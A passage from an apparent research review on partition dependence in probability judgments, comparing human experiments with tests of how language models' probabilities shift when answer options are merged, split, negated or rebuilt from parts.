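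The effect on choices between payments did not replicate. With the case wording, 21% gambled, and with the class wording, 24% did. This difference is in the wrong direction and could easily be chance. In this version, people chose between $10 for certain and $50 if IBM was the best performer, and nobody received the money. The gamble is worth more on average only to someone who thinks it has more than a 1 in 5 chance of paying. The median judgments for the IBM question were 0.10 and 0.05, so neither wording made the gamble attractive to most people, and the wording could have shifted their beliefs without changing their choices.

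Ding and Feldman called the replication mostly successful because three of the four studies supported the original hypothesis. That count includes Study 1a only because they decided, after seeing the data, that support on two of its three questions was enough. A public atlas of replications lists the outcome for *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* as mixed. Both labels seem fair, since wording affected judgments on most of the questions but not all.

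Ding and Feldman suggest that the stock question failed because financial judgments may work differently. Another possible reason is that the case wording didn't make people think of only two possibilities. In the case group, 41% of answers to the stock question were within five percentage points of 1/30, and only 10% were that close to 1/2. The split was almost the same on the lacrosse question, where the survey had told everyone that the league had seven teams. Even on the hottest-day question, more of the case group answered near 1/7 (34%) than near 1/2 (19%). Some of these people may have reached a low number without counting anything, especially on the stock question, where any answer from 0 to 8% was classed as near 1/30. But if many people count the rivals whichever wording they see, a comparison of wordings will understate how much their answers depend on the partition.

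According to the weighted-average formula, the gap between the two groups' mean judgments should equal the gap between their priors times the weight on the prior, 1 − λ. On the weekday question, the means differ by 10 points and the priors by 21, which implies a weight of 0.47. The weight is 0.31 for the job offer, 0.15 for the hottest day, 0.08 for lacrosse and 0.04 for the stock. The wording probably changed the partition for many people on some questions and for few on others. If λ measured only how much people know, they would have to know far more about tomorrow's best-performing stock than about whether the warmest day will be a weekday.

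### Explicit lists and expert judges

An explicit list makes it clearer which partition people are using. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen report five studies of such lists, covering separate events and ranges of a continuous quantity.

In one experiment, some participants judged the probability that a business school other than Wharton would next top the *Business Week* ranking. Others judged the same event from a description that named Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford, followed by "another school other than Wharton". Naming the schools did not raise the judged probability. But when people judged each school as a separate branch, the total for schools other than Wharton rose significantly.

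This result counts against the usual explanation of a similar bias in fault trees, which is that people forget the causes a list leaves out. These schools were obvious, and merely mentioning them had no effect. The result also counts against the 1994 version of support theory, which adds up the supports of named parts. If people weigh each school against all the others on the list, that version gives the single description and the separate branches the same total. The 1997 version allows a difference but doesn't predict one. The ignorance prior predicts a difference because a description with five parts is one category out of two, while five separate branches are five categories out of six, with Wharton as the remaining category in both cases.

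To test the effect of knowledge, Fox and Clemen asked MBA students where two stock indices would close at the end of the year. One list had three branches for 4,000 or below and one for everything above. The other had one branch for 4,000 or below and three for everything above. So the ignorance prior for "4,000 or below" was 75% on the first list and 25% on the second.

The students rated their knowledge of the Jakarta index at a median of 0 out of 10. Their median probability that it would close at 4,000 or below was 75% when three branches covered that range and 25% when one did, which exactly matches the ignorance priors. For the NASDAQ, where their median knowledge rating was 7, the figures were 50% and 25%. Under the weighted-average formula, the weight on the prior is 1 for Jakarta and 0.5 for the NASDAQ.

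The experiment also counters the objection that the choice of categories carries information. Each student used the last digit of their own phone number to decide which index's name to write above each list of ranges. They could see that the ranges had nothing to do with the index, but their probability judgments still depended on the ranges. They had already studied probability and decision trees in the same course.

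Fox and Clemen then asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, academics and practitioners who study methods that rely on these lists, to forecast the size of their society in five years. Half of the members saw five ranges, one of which was "more than 1,000", and gave that range a median probability of 12%. The others saw four ranges above 1,000 and one below, and their median total for the four was 27%.

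The priors in this case were 20% and 80%, and the members' medians differed by only a quarter of that gap. The weighted average gives the prior a weight of 0.25 when fitted to these medians, and Fox and Rottenstreich's odds formula gives it 0.36. Some of the difference between the medians may be a reasonable response to the list of ranges. A member who doesn't know the society's current size could infer from ranges between 400 and 1,000 that it has several hundred members, and there was no phone number to show that the ranges were arbitrary.

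### Learning from observed frequencies

In *Between Ignorance and Truth*, See, Fox and Rottenstreich (2006) tested people who saw the relevant evidence for themselves. As Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe the experiment, participants watched grey and black triangles, circles, squares and diamonds flash on a screen. Their later estimates of how often each shape and colour had appeared leaned towards 1/4 for shapes and 1/2 for colours. More repetitions and slower presentation reduced the bias significantly but did not remove it.

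People may lean this way because they start from 1/n and adjust too little. But the noise model can produce the same pattern if we add one step. Suppose someone misreads memories with probability d, then rescales their n estimates so that they sum to 1. An event with a true proportion of P gets, on average:

((1 − 2d)P + d) / (1 + (n − 2)d)

The estimate equals P when P is 1/n, and otherwise lies between P and 1/n. With d = 0.1, a shape that appears 40% of the time gets an estimate of 0.35, while a colour that appears 40% of the time gets 0.42. A Bayesian sampler that adds imaginary cases to every listed category has the same formula.

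Rescaling could explain the effect in any task where people make a list of answers sum to 100%, which probably includes Fox and Clemen's lists. It can't explain the hottest-day result, because people judged only Sunday and its complement, and under the noise model those two judgments already sum to 1. The wording experiments are therefore better evidence that people count categories, even though their effects are smaller.

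### Sums below one and untypical examples

In all the experiments above, people judged the parts of an event to be more probable when each part had its own category. Other experiments found the reverse. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999) found that people's probabilities for two complementary events added up to less than 1. *The Relation Between Probability and Evidence Judgment* later reported sums both above and below 1.

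Neither version of support theory allows such sums, but the paper's revised formula does. Suppose two hypotheses each have a support of 1, but when judging either one, people count the other's support as 1.5. Each hypothesis then gets a probability of 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.40, for a sum of 0.80. If people count the other's support as only 0.5, the sum is 1.33. The revised formula predicted people's probabilities from their ratings of the evidence more accurately than the original did, whether or not the same people made both judgments. The added flexibility would tend to improve the fit anyway, but the original formula cannot produce these sums.

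Ding and Feldman asked everyone for the probability that each event would happen and, immediately afterward, the probability that it would not. The average answers summed to less than 100% in eight of the ten combinations of event and wording, although most of the shortfalls were only two or three points. The largest was for the class wording of the stock question, where people gave 18% to IBM being the best performer and 75.5% to it not being, a total of 93.5%. This was the only combination for which a separate test found a clear departure from 100%. So the two probabilities sum to roughly 100% when people answer the questions together, though that arrangement makes it easy to subtract the first answer from 100.

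Sloman and colleagues (2004) challenged a different part of support theory in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*. They found that unpacking an event into typical examples and a remainder made little difference to its judged probability, but using atypical examples instead lowered it. They suggested that people interpret a category through its typical members, so a list of atypical members draws attention away from the typical ones, even though the remainder still includes them.

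This result is consistent with the formula but contradicts the rule that naming parts never reduces support. If an event and its rival each have a support of 2, and naming rare examples reduces the event's support to 1.5, its probability falls from 0.50 to 0.43. Dropping the rule would save the theory, but the theory would then need a separate account of which examples come to mind to predict which way unpacking moves a judgment. The ignorance prior doesn't explain the result, because counting the named parts as categories could only raise the event's share.

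### What to expect of a knowledgeable overseer

None of these experiments involved people overseeing AI systems, so applying them to an overseer is an extrapolation. They suggest that the effect shrinks when people know about the particular quantity they are judging. The MBA students' training in probability did not protect them at all on the Jakarta index, but they did better on the NASDAQ because they knew something about it. An overseer who has checked thousands of similar outputs and learned which were faulty should be much less sensitive to the categories on a form. The same overseer would be more like the students judging the Jakarta index when estimating the chance of a kind of failure that has never happened.

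An overseer's form is also more like Fox and Clemen's lists than like a reworded question. In the replication, people often seemed to ignore the partition that a wording suggested, but even decision analysts followed the ranges they were shown. More categories seem likely to raise the judged probability of the events they cover when each category has its own line and its own answer. Examples within a single description may have no effect, or may lower the judgment if they are unusual.

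Suppose an overseer's evidence puts the probability of a fault at 2%, and the overseer is as sensitive to categories as the decision analysts were. The weighted average predicts an answer of 14% on a yes/no question and 6.5% when the fault is one of five listed categories. The odds formula, which is more believable for rare events, predicts 7.6% for the yes/no question and 4.8% for the list. If the rule is to escalate anything above 5%, the odds formula predicts that the overseer would escalate after the yes/no question but not after the list. With a threshold of 20%, both formulas predict that the overseer would not escalate in either format.

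## Do models change their probabilities when answer options are merged, split or asked one at a time?

Almost every model that researchers have tested changes its probabilities when answer options are merged, split or asked one at a time. Merging two options into one usually lowers their total probability, as it does in people. Asking about the options one at a time raises the total in one commercial system and lowers it in an open-weight language model.

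Early tests asked language models to write out probabilities as numbers. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 for probabilities involving 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. "Rainy" and "cold and not rainy" can't both be true, and together they make up "rainy or cold", so the first two probabilities should sum to the third. All four models broke rules of this kind in the same direction as people, giving the parts too much total probability. The errors were smaller in the larger model of each family.

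Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, asked seven models for the probabilities of claims and their negations. The two probabilities added up to a total more than ten points away from 100% for 59% of claims with GPT-4o and 94% with a small Llama-3 model. GPT-4o also failed to give a narrower version of a claim a lower probability than the original in 34% of pairs. That figure probably overstates the model's inconsistency, because Freedman and Toni counted ties as failures, and models that tend to answer in round numbers will often give both versions the same probability.

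### Ten questions about the same item

Li and colleagues changed the options more systematically in their 2026 experiments. They wrote ten linked questions for each of 160 items, and each item has three possible labels. The items are 100 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI and 60 medical research questions from PubMedQA. The PubMedQA labels indicate whether some passages support a "yes", support a "no" or leave the question open.

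Jev and Qwen3.8-27B received the same ten questions, with Qwen's reasoning mode switched off. Nine were yes/no questions, three for each label: whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. The tenth was which of the three labels applies.

This design doesn't require knowing the right labels. A coherent judge's probabilities for the three labels sum to 1, so they must average 1/3, and the probabilities that each label does not apply must average 2/3. The table compares these averages with the systems' answers. Qwen's written probabilities cover only the first two kinds of question.

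| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label X? | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| Is the label not X? | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| Is the label either Y or Z? | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | – |

Jev's separate probabilities for the three labels sum to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. People's probabilities also sum to more than 1 when they judge three or more competing possibilities separately. Qwen's first-token probabilities instead sum to 0.71 on average, and to less than 1 on 132 items.

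On the first question, Qwen's written probabilities sum to about 0.91 for the ChaosNLI items and 1.22 for the PubMedQA items. They look nearly coherent overall only because these two errors cancel. Someone who tested the model on only one of these datasets would have concluded that it was superadditive (ChaosNLI) or subadditive (PubMedQA).

The probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to 1. On average, the sum was off by 0.064 for Jev, 0.293 for Qwen's first-token readout and 0.122 for Qwen's written answers. The written answers were off by more than 0.1 in 12% of pairs, compared with 19% for Jev, but some of their errors were very large.

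These errors would affect decisions. A program that accepts any statement with a probability above 0.5 would reject both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs if it used Qwen's first-token probabilities. If it used Jev's, it would accept both in 31 pairs and reject both in one. Qwen did worst on the label "the second sentence follows from the first". On average, it gave a probability of 0.11 to the statement that this label applies and 0.42 to the statement that it does not.

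Li and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the gap between Jev's and Qwen's errors. Jev's answers vary slightly between repeated requests, but this noise alone would produce an average error of only 0.013. A system that answers close to 0 or 1 has little room for error, so they also compared the two on 253 pairs where both gave similar probabilities to the original statement. Jev's error was 0.028 on these pairs and Qwen's was 0.257. Double negatives such as "not contradiction" were not the main cause of Qwen's error, which rose to 0.385 when they removed the labels that create them.

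The experiment lacks a comparison with ordinary rewording. "Not X" and "either Y or Z" describe the same event, and Jev's answers to them differ by 0.060 on average, about as much as its error on negations. Li and colleagues also cite an audit, *jev-orderby-bench*, which found that paraphrasing a question changed Jev's answers at least as much as negation did. So Jev's error on negations may reflect a general sensitivity to wording. Such sensitivity seems less likely to explain its excess on single labels, which goes in the same direction on nearly every item.

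### Naming the alternatives

Support theory predicts that "either Y or Z" will get at least as much probability as "not X". Both systems instead gave "either Y or Z" less probability on average, by 0.050 for Jev and 0.063 for Qwen's first-token readout.

Sloman and colleagues also found a drop in people's probability judgments, but only when the question listed untypical examples followed by a remainder. Here the two named labels cover the whole event. Every question also began by defining all three labels, so neither wording should have introduced a possibility that wasn't already in the prompt.

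Part of Qwen's drop may come from the readout. On 30% of the "either Y or Z" questions, "yes" and "no" together received less than 0.8 of the next-token probability, perhaps because the model was likely to answer with a label instead. Removing these cases reduced the average error for "X" and "either Y or Z" from 0.343 to 0.278, so most of the error remained.

Both systems also assigned "either Y or Z" a lower probability than the sum of their probabilities for Y and Z asked separately, by 0.137 for Jev and 0.041 for Qwen. Qwen is mildly subadditive on this comparison even though its three single-label probabilities sum to far less than 1. Calling a model subadditive or superadditive therefore means little without specifying the questions it was asked.

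Jev's errors were larger when it was unsure. Its average error on a statement and its negation was 0.142 when the statement's probability was between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when it was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. This resembles the human results, in which people who knew more about a quantity depended less on the partition. Qwen's first-token errors, however, were about as large when it was confident (0.272) as when it was not (0.296).

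### Separate questions or one list

The probability of a label in a list question differed from its probability in a separate yes/no question by an average of 0.091 for Jev and 0.131 for Qwen's first-token readout.

Rescaling the yes/no answers to sum to 1 did not make them match the list answers. If Jev gives 0.60, 0.40 and 0.14 to the three labels separately, dividing each by their sum of 1.14 gives 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. The list question would give the same numbers if the formats differed only in their totals. After rescaling, Jev's answers differed from its list answers by 0.096 on average, slightly more than before. Qwen's moved closer to its list answers, but a difference of 0.085 remained.

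So the format changes how a model compares the labels with each other, as well as how much probability it gives them in total. If partition dependence pulls a model towards equal shares, the model should give a label more probability on average in a yes/no question, which suggests two possibilities, than in the list, which has three. The list average is always 1/3 because the three probabilities must sum to 1. Jev's yes/no average was higher than that, at 0.380, but Qwen's was lower, at 0.238.

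Counting possibilities can't be the whole explanation even for Jev. Another audit that Li and colleagues cite, *jev-calibration-audit*, compared yes/no questions with two-option lists. Both formats have two possibilities, yet Jev's answers differed by 0.125 on average. Any experiment that compares a yes/no question with a longer list will therefore mix this format effect with any effect of the number of options.

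Asking the questions together or separately made no difference. When Li and colleagues sent all ten questions about an item in one request, in shuffled order, Jev's answers changed no more than when the same request was repeated. Its average error on negations was still 0.064.

### Merging two options

In *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, Noh, Hong and Kang (2026) changed the list of answer options when they tested d3, a family of typed-decision models that answer multiple-choice questions about images.

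One question asks where a guitar is relative to a dog. The smallest model gave the correct option, "upper left", a probability of 0.98. When Noh and colleagues merged "upper left" and "bottom right" into one option, leaving "center" as the only alternative, the model gave the merged option 0.31 and chose "center". The merged option should have received at least 0.98, because it is true whenever "upper left" is true.

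In another question, about the number of beds in a picture, the same model gives "1" a probability of 0.95 but gives "1 or 3" only 0.22. The probability of "2" rises from 0.04 to 0.74. In both cases the model favors the right answer when it is listed alone, but not when the option also includes a wrong answer.

The full test had 1,050 questions from seven benchmarks, with three to six options each. Noh and colleagues asked each question with its options in three orders and averaged the results to get a baseline. They then merged random pairs of options, divided the whole list into random groups, dropped an option, or added one from a different question. This produced 3,427 merged options.

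The table shows the average difference between a merged option's probability and the total probability of its members in the original question. A negative number means the merged option got less than that total.

| Parameters (billions) | All merged options (points) | Those containing the correct answer | Those without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | −11.5 | −14.4 | −8.5 |
| 2.2 | −9.0 | −12.0 | −6.0 |
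| 4.5 | −9.3 | −11.9 | −6.8 |
| 8.4 | −8.7 | −11.1 | −6.4 |
| 26 | −5.4 | −6.7 | −4.0 |

The largest model's average error is about half that of the smallest, but the error falls little between 2.2 and 8.4 billion parameters. Five sizes from one family are not enough to predict the error of a much larger model.

In 31% of cases, the smallest model gave the merged option at least five points less than its likeliest member. This is a more serious failure than giving it less than the sum of its members. Someone who leans towards equal shares would give a merged option less than that sum, because it takes up one line on the list instead of two. But they would never give it less than one of its members, because the merged option includes all the evidence for that member and each line on a shorter list starts with a larger share.

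The smallest model's errors were about the same whether it answered the original question correctly (11.0 points too little) or incorrectly (12.2 points too little). The errors also didn't depend on the word "or". Noh and colleagues tried "either X or Y", "one of: X, Y", "any of the following: X; Y" and "X / Y". The first three produced about as much disagreement as "X or Y", and the slash produced more.

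A merged option's probability was closer to an average of its members than to their sum. Suppose a model gives 0.60 to A, 0.10 to B and 0.30 to C. The odds of A against C are 2, and the odds of B against C are 1/3. Adding these gives odds of 2.33 for "A or B", or a probability of 0.70, as coherence requires. Their ordinary average gives a probability of 0.54, and their geometric mean (the square root of their product) gives 0.45, both lower than the probability of A alone.

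At each of the four smaller model sizes, the sum was the least accurate of the predictions that Noh and colleagues compared. The geometric mean was the most accurate at the three smallest sizes, and the ordinary average was the most accurate at 8.4 billion parameters. Neither was very accurate in the larger models, so averaging describes the pattern only roughly.

Merging options changed decisions as well as probabilities. With the smallest model, a program that accepted any option with a probability above 0.5 would, in 18.6% of cases, make a different decision about a merged option from the one implied by the original question. Ordinary training on correct answers made that model more accurate but left the merging error at 12.3 points. CORE, a training method that uses regrouped versions of each question, reduced the inconsistency.

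### Order and the form of the answer

Some of the disagreement between a model's answers to a regrouped question and to the original comes from the order of the options. Noh and colleagues measured the disagreement as the amount of probability that would have to move between options to make the two answers agree. It averaged 14.8 points for the smallest d3 model, and order alone could account for about 3.3 of those points.

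Order mattered much more in Qwen3-VL, a family of general-purpose language models that also accept images. Noh and colleagues tested three sizes, using the probabilities the models assigned to the option letters. The models' answers to regrouped questions differed from their answers to the original questions by 21.7 to 23.8 points, but order could account for well over half of this difference in the largest model.

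The smallest Qwen3-VL model gave merged options only 1.0 point too little probability on average. But it gave 23% of them at least five points less than their most likely member, so large errors in both directions must have nearly cancelled out. The other two models gave merged options 7.4 and 5.8 points too little.

When the smallest model had to write out the text of an option, it often wrote something that wasn't on the list, such as "8" when the option was "5 or 8". It put 93% of its probability on the listed options in the original questions, 64% after two options were merged and 44% when the whole list was divided into groups. A model may give "5 or 8" a low probability because its form is less usual than that of an answer such as "8", whatever the model's judgment about the picture.

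Noh and colleagues also changed the number of options without merging any. Adding an option from another question, such as adding "television" to a list of possible numbers of curtains, shifted the smallest model's relative probabilities for the original options by 5.5 points, no more than reordering them did. Dropping an option had a similar effect in that model but a larger one in the models with 4.5 and 8.4 billion parameters (14.0 and 12.2 points). This may be because, when a model gives one option nearly all the probability, dropping that option leaves only options with probabilities close to zero, whose proportions are unstable.

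Neither change is a good test of whether models count categories. Few people would give any probability to "television" as an answer to how many curtains there are, whereas the extra branches in Fox and Clemen's experiments were all plausible outcomes. The merged options were artificial because each listed its members. Noh and colleagues did not test names such as "left half", which cover several positions without listing them.

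### Broad categories and long lists

Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, did use broad names, and much longer lists. The experiment covered 2,500 short texts from three datasets, each with 50 to 150 specific labels grouped into 6 to 18 broad categories. One dataset sorts requests to a digital assistant into 150 intentions, such as paying a bill, and groups these into ten areas, such as banking.

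Joy asked two typed-decision models, Jev and Laya, to choose among the specific labels and, in a separate question, among the broad categories. The probabilities for the labels in a category should sum to the probability of that category. For Jev, 22 to 35 points of probability would have to move between categories to make the summed label probabilities match the category probabilities, depending on the dataset. For Laya, a small open model, 42 to 69 points would have to move.

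These disagreements are much larger than those Noh and colleagues found in the d3 models, but they probably exaggerate the effect of merging. For the request "can you help me pay my electricity bill", Jev gave a probability of 1.000 to the correct specific label, "pay bill". The broad question offered both "banking" and "utility". The dataset puts bill payments under banking, but Jev gave banking zero and favoured utility, which is a reasonable reading of "utility".

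Jev's accuracy suggests that this happened often. In that dataset it chose the right specific label for 91.0% of requests but the right broad category for only 68.3%. The gap probably comes from a difference between how Jev and the dataset apply the category names, rather than from Jev misunderstanding the requests.

Laya's results have two other problems. Just reordering the list of specific labels moved about half of its probability. Its software also adjusts the model's confidence according to the number of options. Before converting the model's scores into probabilities, it divides them by a temperature of about 1.9 for two options and 0.5 for eleven or more.

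Suppose one option scores 1 point higher than another. In a list of two options, the odds in its favor are e^(1/1.9), or about 1.7 to 1. In a list of eleven, the same scores give odds of e^(1/0.5), or about 7.4 to 1. The developers chose the temperatures 1.9 and 0.5 to improve calibration for lists of each length, but these settings create partition dependence regardless of what the model has learned.

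### GPT-5 and human judges

The most capable model in these tests made far fewer errors. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5 with 553 Americans who had answered questions from Huang and colleagues shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person gave 78 probabilities, some for single events, such as Joe Biden winning Ohio, and some for combinations, such as Donald Trump winning Nevada or Biden winning Georgia. GPT-5 answered the same questions 553 times, each time prompted with one participant's age, gender, education and home state.

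When people gave probabilities for the two candidates in a single state, their totals differed from 100% by 25 points on average, compared with 0.004 points for GPT-5. For the four possible combinations of winners in two states, people's totals differed from 100% by 125 points on average, so many must have been above 200%. GPT-5's totals were off by about 0.1 points.

GPT-5 wrongly gave "A or B" a lower probability than A in 18.7% of its judgments of such events, compared with 57.5% for people. When people made this error, they often rated "A or B" below both A and B (40% of cases), but GPT-5 almost never did (0.5%). These rates aren't directly comparable with the 31% for the smallest d3 model, because they include any shortfall, while Noh and colleagues counted only shortfalls of at least five points.

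GPT-5 had information about who won the election, although it was instructed to answer as if it did not. To check whether this made the task easier, Imannezhad and colleagues repeated the task with 100 of the profiles and unnamed candidates in the 2028 election. GPT-5 made the "A or B" error slightly less often than before (14.7%), so hindsight doesn't explain its success.

The near-perfect totals for a single state are less impressive than they look, because GPT-5 could have subtracted its probability for one candidate from 100% to get the other. It had access to its last seven answers, to imitate human working memory, and the six questions about single states came first, so its answer for the first candidate was always available when it judged the second. People had the same opportunity and largely failed to use it, so the comparison is fair in that sense. But the totals don't show that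 GPT-5's answers would add up to 100% in separate conversations, and software often sends each question to a model separately.

GPT-5 also reasoned before it answered, while Li and colleagues had turned Qwen's reasoning off. The difference between the two models could therefore come from reasoning, size, training or the visible answers. Nobody has run GPT-5 on the same questions with these factors removed one at a time.

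### Case wordings, class wordings and numbers of bins

No published experiment appears to give the case and class wordings to a current frontier model, or to divide the same quantity into different numbers of bins. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and is no longer at the frontier, and Imannezhad and colleagues did not vary how many possibilities a question suggested. Andrews and Sarkar used forecasts of stock returns, which would suit such a test, but always with the same four bins. A model could answer coherently about every combination of those four bins and still change its probabilities when the same range is split into eight.

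Li and colleagues' yes/no and list questions come closest to testing this, but they change both the number of possibilities and the form of the answer. Fox and Rottenstreich's experiments changed only the wording, and they would be easy to run on a language model, with a separate conversation for each wording.

The results also come from a handful of systems and mostly from short questions, and the merging experiment used at most six options. For most of the questions, the model could find the answer in a short text or picture. People depended most on the partition when they had almost no other information, as with the closing level of the Jakarta index. Apart from those about elections and stock returns, the experiments on models included few such questions.

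## Do a model's direct estimates match those it builds from parts?

Often they don't, although the best models in one recent test came close. A model can estimate an event's probability directly, or it can estimate the probability under each of several circumstances and average the results. The two estimates should be equal. When they differ, which one is more accurate depends on the model and the question.

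### The law of total probability

Suppose exactly one of several circumstances z holds. Additivity implies that the probability of an event X is the sum of the probabilities of "X and z" for each circumstance. The probability of "X and z" is P(z) × P(X|z), where P(X|z) is the probability of X if z is true. This gives the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X|z)

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gives an example about a fictional textile plant that may close by the end of the year. A newspaper, the Vigoum Gazette, reports that it won't. Some sources are careful and others are careless, and the reader has to infer from past records which kind the Gazette is. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The probability that the plant closes is 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is:

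0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

A model that gives these values for the parts but answers 0.40 when asked directly about the plant is incoherent. Any direct answer below 0.114 or above 0.374 would conflict with the two conditional probabilities, whatever the chance that the Gazette is careful.

In this test, researchers divide the circumstances that might lie behind the answer, which is always "closes" or "doesn't close". When they merge answer options, they divide the possible answers themselves, so the parts combine as a plain sum. Here the parts combine as a weighted average, and the model can get the weights wrong as well as the conditional probabilities.

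### Seven models on the same questions

Potash gave seven models 90 items of this kind. Some were about the reliability of news sources, and others were about which of three faults a machine had. The rest were claims with several parts, which used invented names so that models could not answer from memory. Some versions stated every relevant probability, while others used only words such as "usually". Potash generated all the items from known numbers, so each has an exact correct answer.

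Models gave each probability in a separate conversation, so they couldn't see their earlier answers and make the next one fit, as GPT-5 could in the election study. Two circumstances required five conversations, and three required seven.

Potash measured the gap between the direct and rebuilt estimates in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. In the plant example, a direct answer of 0.40 and a rebuilt estimate of 0.307 would give a gap of 0.41.

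| Model | Mean gap | Persistent gap | Noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1,100 |

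The mean gap was only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. Both were significantly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku.

All seven models did well on simpler checks. Each model's probabilities for a full set of alternatives typically summed to within 0.02 of 1, even though each probability came from a separate conversation. Qwen did much worse on a similar check in Li and colleagues' experiment, but the systems and questions differ too much to say why.

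The gaps were also close to zero when the prompt stated every number and asked about a single source or fault. They were largest for claims that had several parts and evidence given only in words, averaging 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. On machine faults described in words, their gaps were only 0.08 and 0.11, so turning words into numbers was not the main difficulty.

### Unstable answers and persistent gaps

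A gap can appear because a model's answers vary from one request to the next, even if its judgments don't conflict on average. To distinguish this instability from persistent inconsistency, Potash asked 60 of the items in three wordings, which began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Gaps of +0.3, 0 and −0.3 for one item cancel out, which indicates instability, while three gaps of +0.3 indicate a persistent inconsistency.

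Even a coherent model's three gaps will rarely average exactly zero, so Potash subtracted the amount that noise should contribute:

(persistent gap)² = mean of (average gap)² − (noise)²/3

Gemini's noise of 0.50, for example, would alone produce a typical average gap of 0.50/√3, or about 0.29. Removing that contribution leaves its persistent gap of 0.28. Each wording was asked only once, so the noise includes ordinary variation between runs as well as the effect of wording.

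The persistent gap was clearly above zero for Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol's gap was small, and was detectable mainly because its answers were so stable. DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most items but had large, consistent gaps on a few. Its persistent gap was larger than its mean gap because the formula squares the gaps, which gives more weight to large ones.

GLM and Gemini have the same mean gap, but Potash concludes that GLM is mostly unstable while Gemini is inconsistent. This contrast is tentative because the 95% intervals for their persistent gaps (0 to 0.25 for GLM and 0.10 to 0.40 for Gemini) overlap considerably. The distinction still matters in practice because averaging repeated answers would reduce noise but would not remove a persistent gap.

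A fixed correction wouldn't remove the persistent gaps either, because they differed in size and direction from item to item. Overall, Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers were slightly higher than their rebuilt estimates, while Gemini's were slightly lower.

Longer reasoning was not associated with smaller gaps between direct estimates and those built from parts. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, but they also differ from the others in size and training. Comparing different wordings of the same question to the same model avoids this problem, and there the amount of reasoning had little correlation with coherence (−0.08 to 0.13). Some reasoning might still produce more coherent estimates than none, but Potash did not test any model with reasoning turned off.

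### Does a gap indicate an error?

Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The average error was about two to five times as large when the gap was above 0.5 as when the gap was 0.1 or less.

This relationship is partly a matter of arithmetic. As in the example of the coloured tokens, inconsistent answers can't all be close to the truth, so a gap of 0.5 between the two estimates means at least one is off by 0.25 or more. Hard questions may also increase both the gap and the error. The gap is no less useful as a warning, since anyone can calculate it without knowing the correct answer.

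A small gap between the two estimates is less informative, because both can contain the same error. Even when the two estimates nearly agreed, the models' direct answers were off by 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds on average, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. A model that takes "usually" to mean 70% when the hidden value is 90% may make that mistake in both estimates. *Probability Contracts* (2026) uses questions with exact answers to measure such shared error separately from disagreement between the estimates.

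The link is weaker in an earlier comparison between models. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, 2024) tested models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini on questions about real events. One of their ten checks was whether forecasts followed the law of total probability with two circumstances. They compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts and the outcomes (counted as 1 or 0).

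The correlation ranged from −0.11 to 0.77 for the law of total probability, depending on the set of questions and the measure of inconsistency. It was much steadier, at 0.69 to 0.92, for the rule that P(A) × P(B|A) must equal P(A and B). These results are compatible with Potash's, because a gap could identify a model's worst answers without being a good way to rank models.

Removing an inconsistency doesn't necessarily remove the error behind it. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to make them more consistent, but this did not reliably improve their accuracy. Improving accuracy may have a stronger effect on consistency than the reverse. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a finding that training models to forecast outcomes reduced their inconsistency, though the training did not directly target it.

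### Dividing a population into subgroups

In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf and colleagues (2026) repeatedly split a population in two, asked models about each subgroup, and used the law of total probability to combine the answers into an estimate for the whole population. They then compared the estimates from coarser and finer divisions.

Suppose a model estimates that 58% of adults support a policy. Asked separately about younger and older adults, who each make up half the population, it gives 60% and 40%, which average 50%. Asked instead about four groups of equal size, it gives 66%, 50%, 42% and 30%. These average 47%, which is a third estimate of the same share.

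Wolf and colleagues found widespread mismatches between frontier models' direct estimates and those built from parts, across several subject areas. When they asked models to answer as members of particular groups, estimates built from finer subgroups often matched human data better than direct estimates did. They call this pattern the macro fallacy and found it with different ways of splitting the population and different estimation tasks. They suggest that models have relevant information about subgroups but don't reliably use it when estimating for the whole group.

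Averaging could also produce some of the improvement. If a model's errors for four equal groups are independent and typically eight points each, the error of their average is typically four points. Asking the direct question four times and averaging the answers would help separate this benefit from better knowledge of the subgroups.

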